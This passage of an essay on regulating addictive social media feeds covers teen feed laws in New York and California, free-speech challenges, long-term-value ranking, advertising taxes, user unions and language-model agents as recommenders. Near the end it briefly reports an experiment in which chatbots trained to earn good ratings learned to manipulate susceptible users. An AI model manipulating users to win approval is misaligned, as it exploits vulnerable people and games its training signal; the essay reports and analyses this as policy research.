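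New York's rules apply to platforms whose users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on such feeds, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The rules exclude search results, private messages and posts that a user expressly asks for. A feed of accounts that a child follows can also be excluded (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). A 14-year-old could therefore still scroll through friends' posts all evening, with likes and streaks intact. California's AB 1709 removes more of these features. *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the bill was so broad that it amounted to a ban on social media for teenagers.

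These laws fit the view that children are vulnerable before any platform affects them. The exception for parental consent fits it less well, because a parent's permission does not make a feed easier to stop watching. The desert case also suggests that consent does not rule out exploitation. A rule that covers a whole group at once can also help with a collective trap, because a child misses less when their friends have the same restrictions.

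It is too early to know whether the laws work. Switching off X's ranking had no significant effect on adults' wellbeing, and Moehring and colleagues warn that chronological feeds reward spam, because whoever posts most often appears most often at the top.

New York has also passed a law requiring platforms to warn users about addictive features. Mion (2026) reports in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* that the law faces a legal challenge. A warning is the natural remedy if the wrong is hidden influence. It does much less for someone who knows the app is hard to put down and stays on it anyway. It could even backfire, because Anderson and Wood found that people who thought of their Instagram use as an addiction felt less in control of it.

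### Whether rules on design restrict speech

Opponents of these laws argue that choosing what to show people is a form of editing, which the US First Amendment protects. The writer Mike Masnick makes a related argument against the March verdicts on Meta and YouTube in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He says nobody would get hooked on an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations if every post were a video of paint drying, and concludes that these features do harm only through the posts they deliver. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory".

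The example shows that design has no effect without posts people want to see, but design may still add to their effect. Faulty brakes hurt nobody while a car is parked, but they are still to blame if they make it crash. Researchers can test what design contributes by keeping the posts the same and changing how the app presents them. When Kim and Kim interrupted people watching short videos, it helped them stop, even though no videos were censored.

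Judge Edward Davila gave a different reply in August 2026, when he refused to block SB 976. The platforms relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that protects their decisions about which posts to allow. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Davila accepted that banning posts about self-harm expresses a value. But he found no message in a platform's recommendation of cat videos when it is based on a model's prediction that the user will watch them. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

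Comparing a feed to a mirror is kinder to platforms than their critics should want, because a mirror does not choose what to show according to how long people will look. Davila's reasoning also fits some feeds better than others. When X withholds credit from posts that solicit replies, it is arguably judging what makes a good post. If ranking by a company's own idea of quality is protected speech and ranking by predicted engagement is not, a state may find it easier to forbid the second than to require the first. In the United States, a law that singled out videos about sadness or body image, as the Commission's case against TikTok does, would also be more open to the free-speech objection than a law about personalisation in general.

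In this early ruling, Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win. Other judges have not yet considered the newer laws.

NetChoice, the trade group behind the New York lawsuits, also objects that California's law usurps the role of parents and forces companies to collect sensitive data from adults as well as children. The objection about parents is weak where a parent can give consent, but the one about data is stronger because a platform can't treat children differently without finding out which users are children. New York requires at least one way to prove age without a government ID, which reduces the burden on adults but doesn't remove it.

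### Ranking for long-term value

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep personalised ranking but aim it at long-term user value. They think today's feeds and chronological ones are not the only options. They quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. The proposed ranking would rely less on clicks and passive scrolling, and more on stronger signals such as survey answers, purchases and long comments. Long comments seem the least reliable of these, since people also write them when they are angry.

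To check the results, platforms would have to run holdout experiments, in which some users go without a design change for at least a year. Suppose 100 users each spend an hour a day on an app, and a new ranking raises this to 63 minutes. A two-week test shows a gain of 5 per cent. But if the new ranking also drives away eight of the users within a year, total use falls from 6,000 minutes a day to 5,796, and only the longer test would detect the fall.

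Kleinberg and colleagues' model and the collective trap both suggest, though, that people may stay without being better off. A holdout experiment that measured only who stayed would count these people as successes. Platforms would also need to ask users whether they were glad they had spent the time there, and to publish the answers.

This remedy suits critics who object to platforms using people's weak self-control. Moehring and colleagues also partly address the structural view, because they want companies to disclose how they judge the teams that build feeds. An engineer whose bonus depends on this month's viewing time will find it hard to care about users' satisfaction next year. A legal requirement would also bind every platform, so those that held back would not lose users' time to a rival. However, they propose making long-term value the default only for minors in the United States,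 but for everyone elsewhere.

Even if users were always glad to have read their feeds, the company would still earn the same advertising money and have the same control over what millions of people see.

### Bargaining, switching and taxing

Benn and Lazar's complaint is about power, so the remedy that fits it is to give users some collective control. One possibility is a union that bargains over its members' data. But if a sample of a fifth of the population is enough to train a predictive model, as the estimate they cite suggests, the union would have to sign up more than four-fifths of the population to withhold the data a company needs. That would probably be hard, since Bursztyn and colleagues could not recruit two-thirds of the students at a single university.

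Withholding attention works with far fewer people than withholding data, because a tenth of the users bring in roughly a tenth of the advertising revenue. A users' union could therefore bargain over advertising or ranking long before it could bargain over data. A public body with legal authority over the data would not need to recruit anyone, but it would give a government the knowledge and power that Benn and Lazar find worrying in a company.

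Another remedy is interoperability, which lets people on one service reach people on another, as they can with email. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp and Messenger to connect with rival messaging services that ask, but it does not require the same of social feeds. If it did, someone could leave Instagram and still see friends' photographs, which would weaken the collective trap and make it easier to refuse bad terms. Interoperability would probably help less on TikTok, where friends seem to be less of a reason to stay. It could also intensify competition for people's time.

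Taxes on advertising act on the incentive itself. In the earlier example of two platforms, maximising engagement brings a company $40 million in extra revenue and costs $10 million, whatever its rival does. With a tax at rate t on all advertising revenue, maximising still pays as long as

40 × (1 − t) > 10, that is, when t is below 75 per cent.

Maryland, which in 2021 passed the first tax on digital advertising revenue in the United States, charges at most 10 per cent. At that rate the tax would raise money without changing the feed. The money would address part of the complaint that companies keep too much of the wealth users help to create, unless companies pass the tax on to advertisers and eventually to shoppers.

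The economist Paul Romer has proposed a tax whose rate rises with a company's revenue, partly to encourage subscriptions. Suppose the two platforms pay 80 per cent on revenue above $100 million and nothing below it. If both show restraint, each earns $100 million, and if one then began maximising engagement, it would end up with $98 million. But if both are already maximising engagement, each earns $90 million, and if only one stopped, it would fall to $60 million. The tax would give neither platform a reason to abandon restraint once both had adopted it, but they would still need a rule or an agreement to get there.

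### Agents that choose posts for their users

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that current recommender systems depend on surveillance, concentrate power and compromise users' agency. They propose taking the ranking away from platforms. People would instead describe what they want in ordinary language, and an agent built on a language model would find matching posts.

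Maya could ask for recipes and conservation news, and nothing funny after eleven at night. The agent would not need a record of her pauses to follow this, so it would have less chance to learn when she is weak. She would also decide in advance, as people in the experiment did when they set time limits on their phones. She could still tell the agent at 1 a.m. to ignore her instructions, but most people in the experiment kept their limits. The proposal therefore appeals to critics of manipulation as well as to structural critics, though there can be no evidence that it works at scale until many people use such agents.

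Whether an agent escapes the incentives of a feed depends on who pays for the agent. Suppose it reads 1,000 posts a day for 2 cents a day, or about $7 a year. A subscription could cover that. But a company could offer the agent free and sell adverts. If a user again brings in $55 a year, the company would earn more from someone who kept reading. The agent might also know its user better than a feed does, because people tell chatbots things they would never reveal by scrolling. The Digital Fairness Act's provisions on compulsive use already cover some interactions with AI.

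A subscription would not remove the problem if the company trained its agent to earn good ratings. In the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, chatbots trained that way learned to manipulate susceptible users. A subscription would also do little about the problem of power if most people got their agents from the same two or three companies, whose models would influence what they read. Users would be safer if they could choose between many agents, inspect the instructions their own agent follows, and move those instructions to another agent.

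An agent also needs access to the posts. A platform that gives an agent this access loses control of the ranking, and perhaps of where adverts appear, so it has good commercial reasons to refuse. Without a law requiring interoperability, users might be able to choose their agents only on platforms that would lose little by allowing it.
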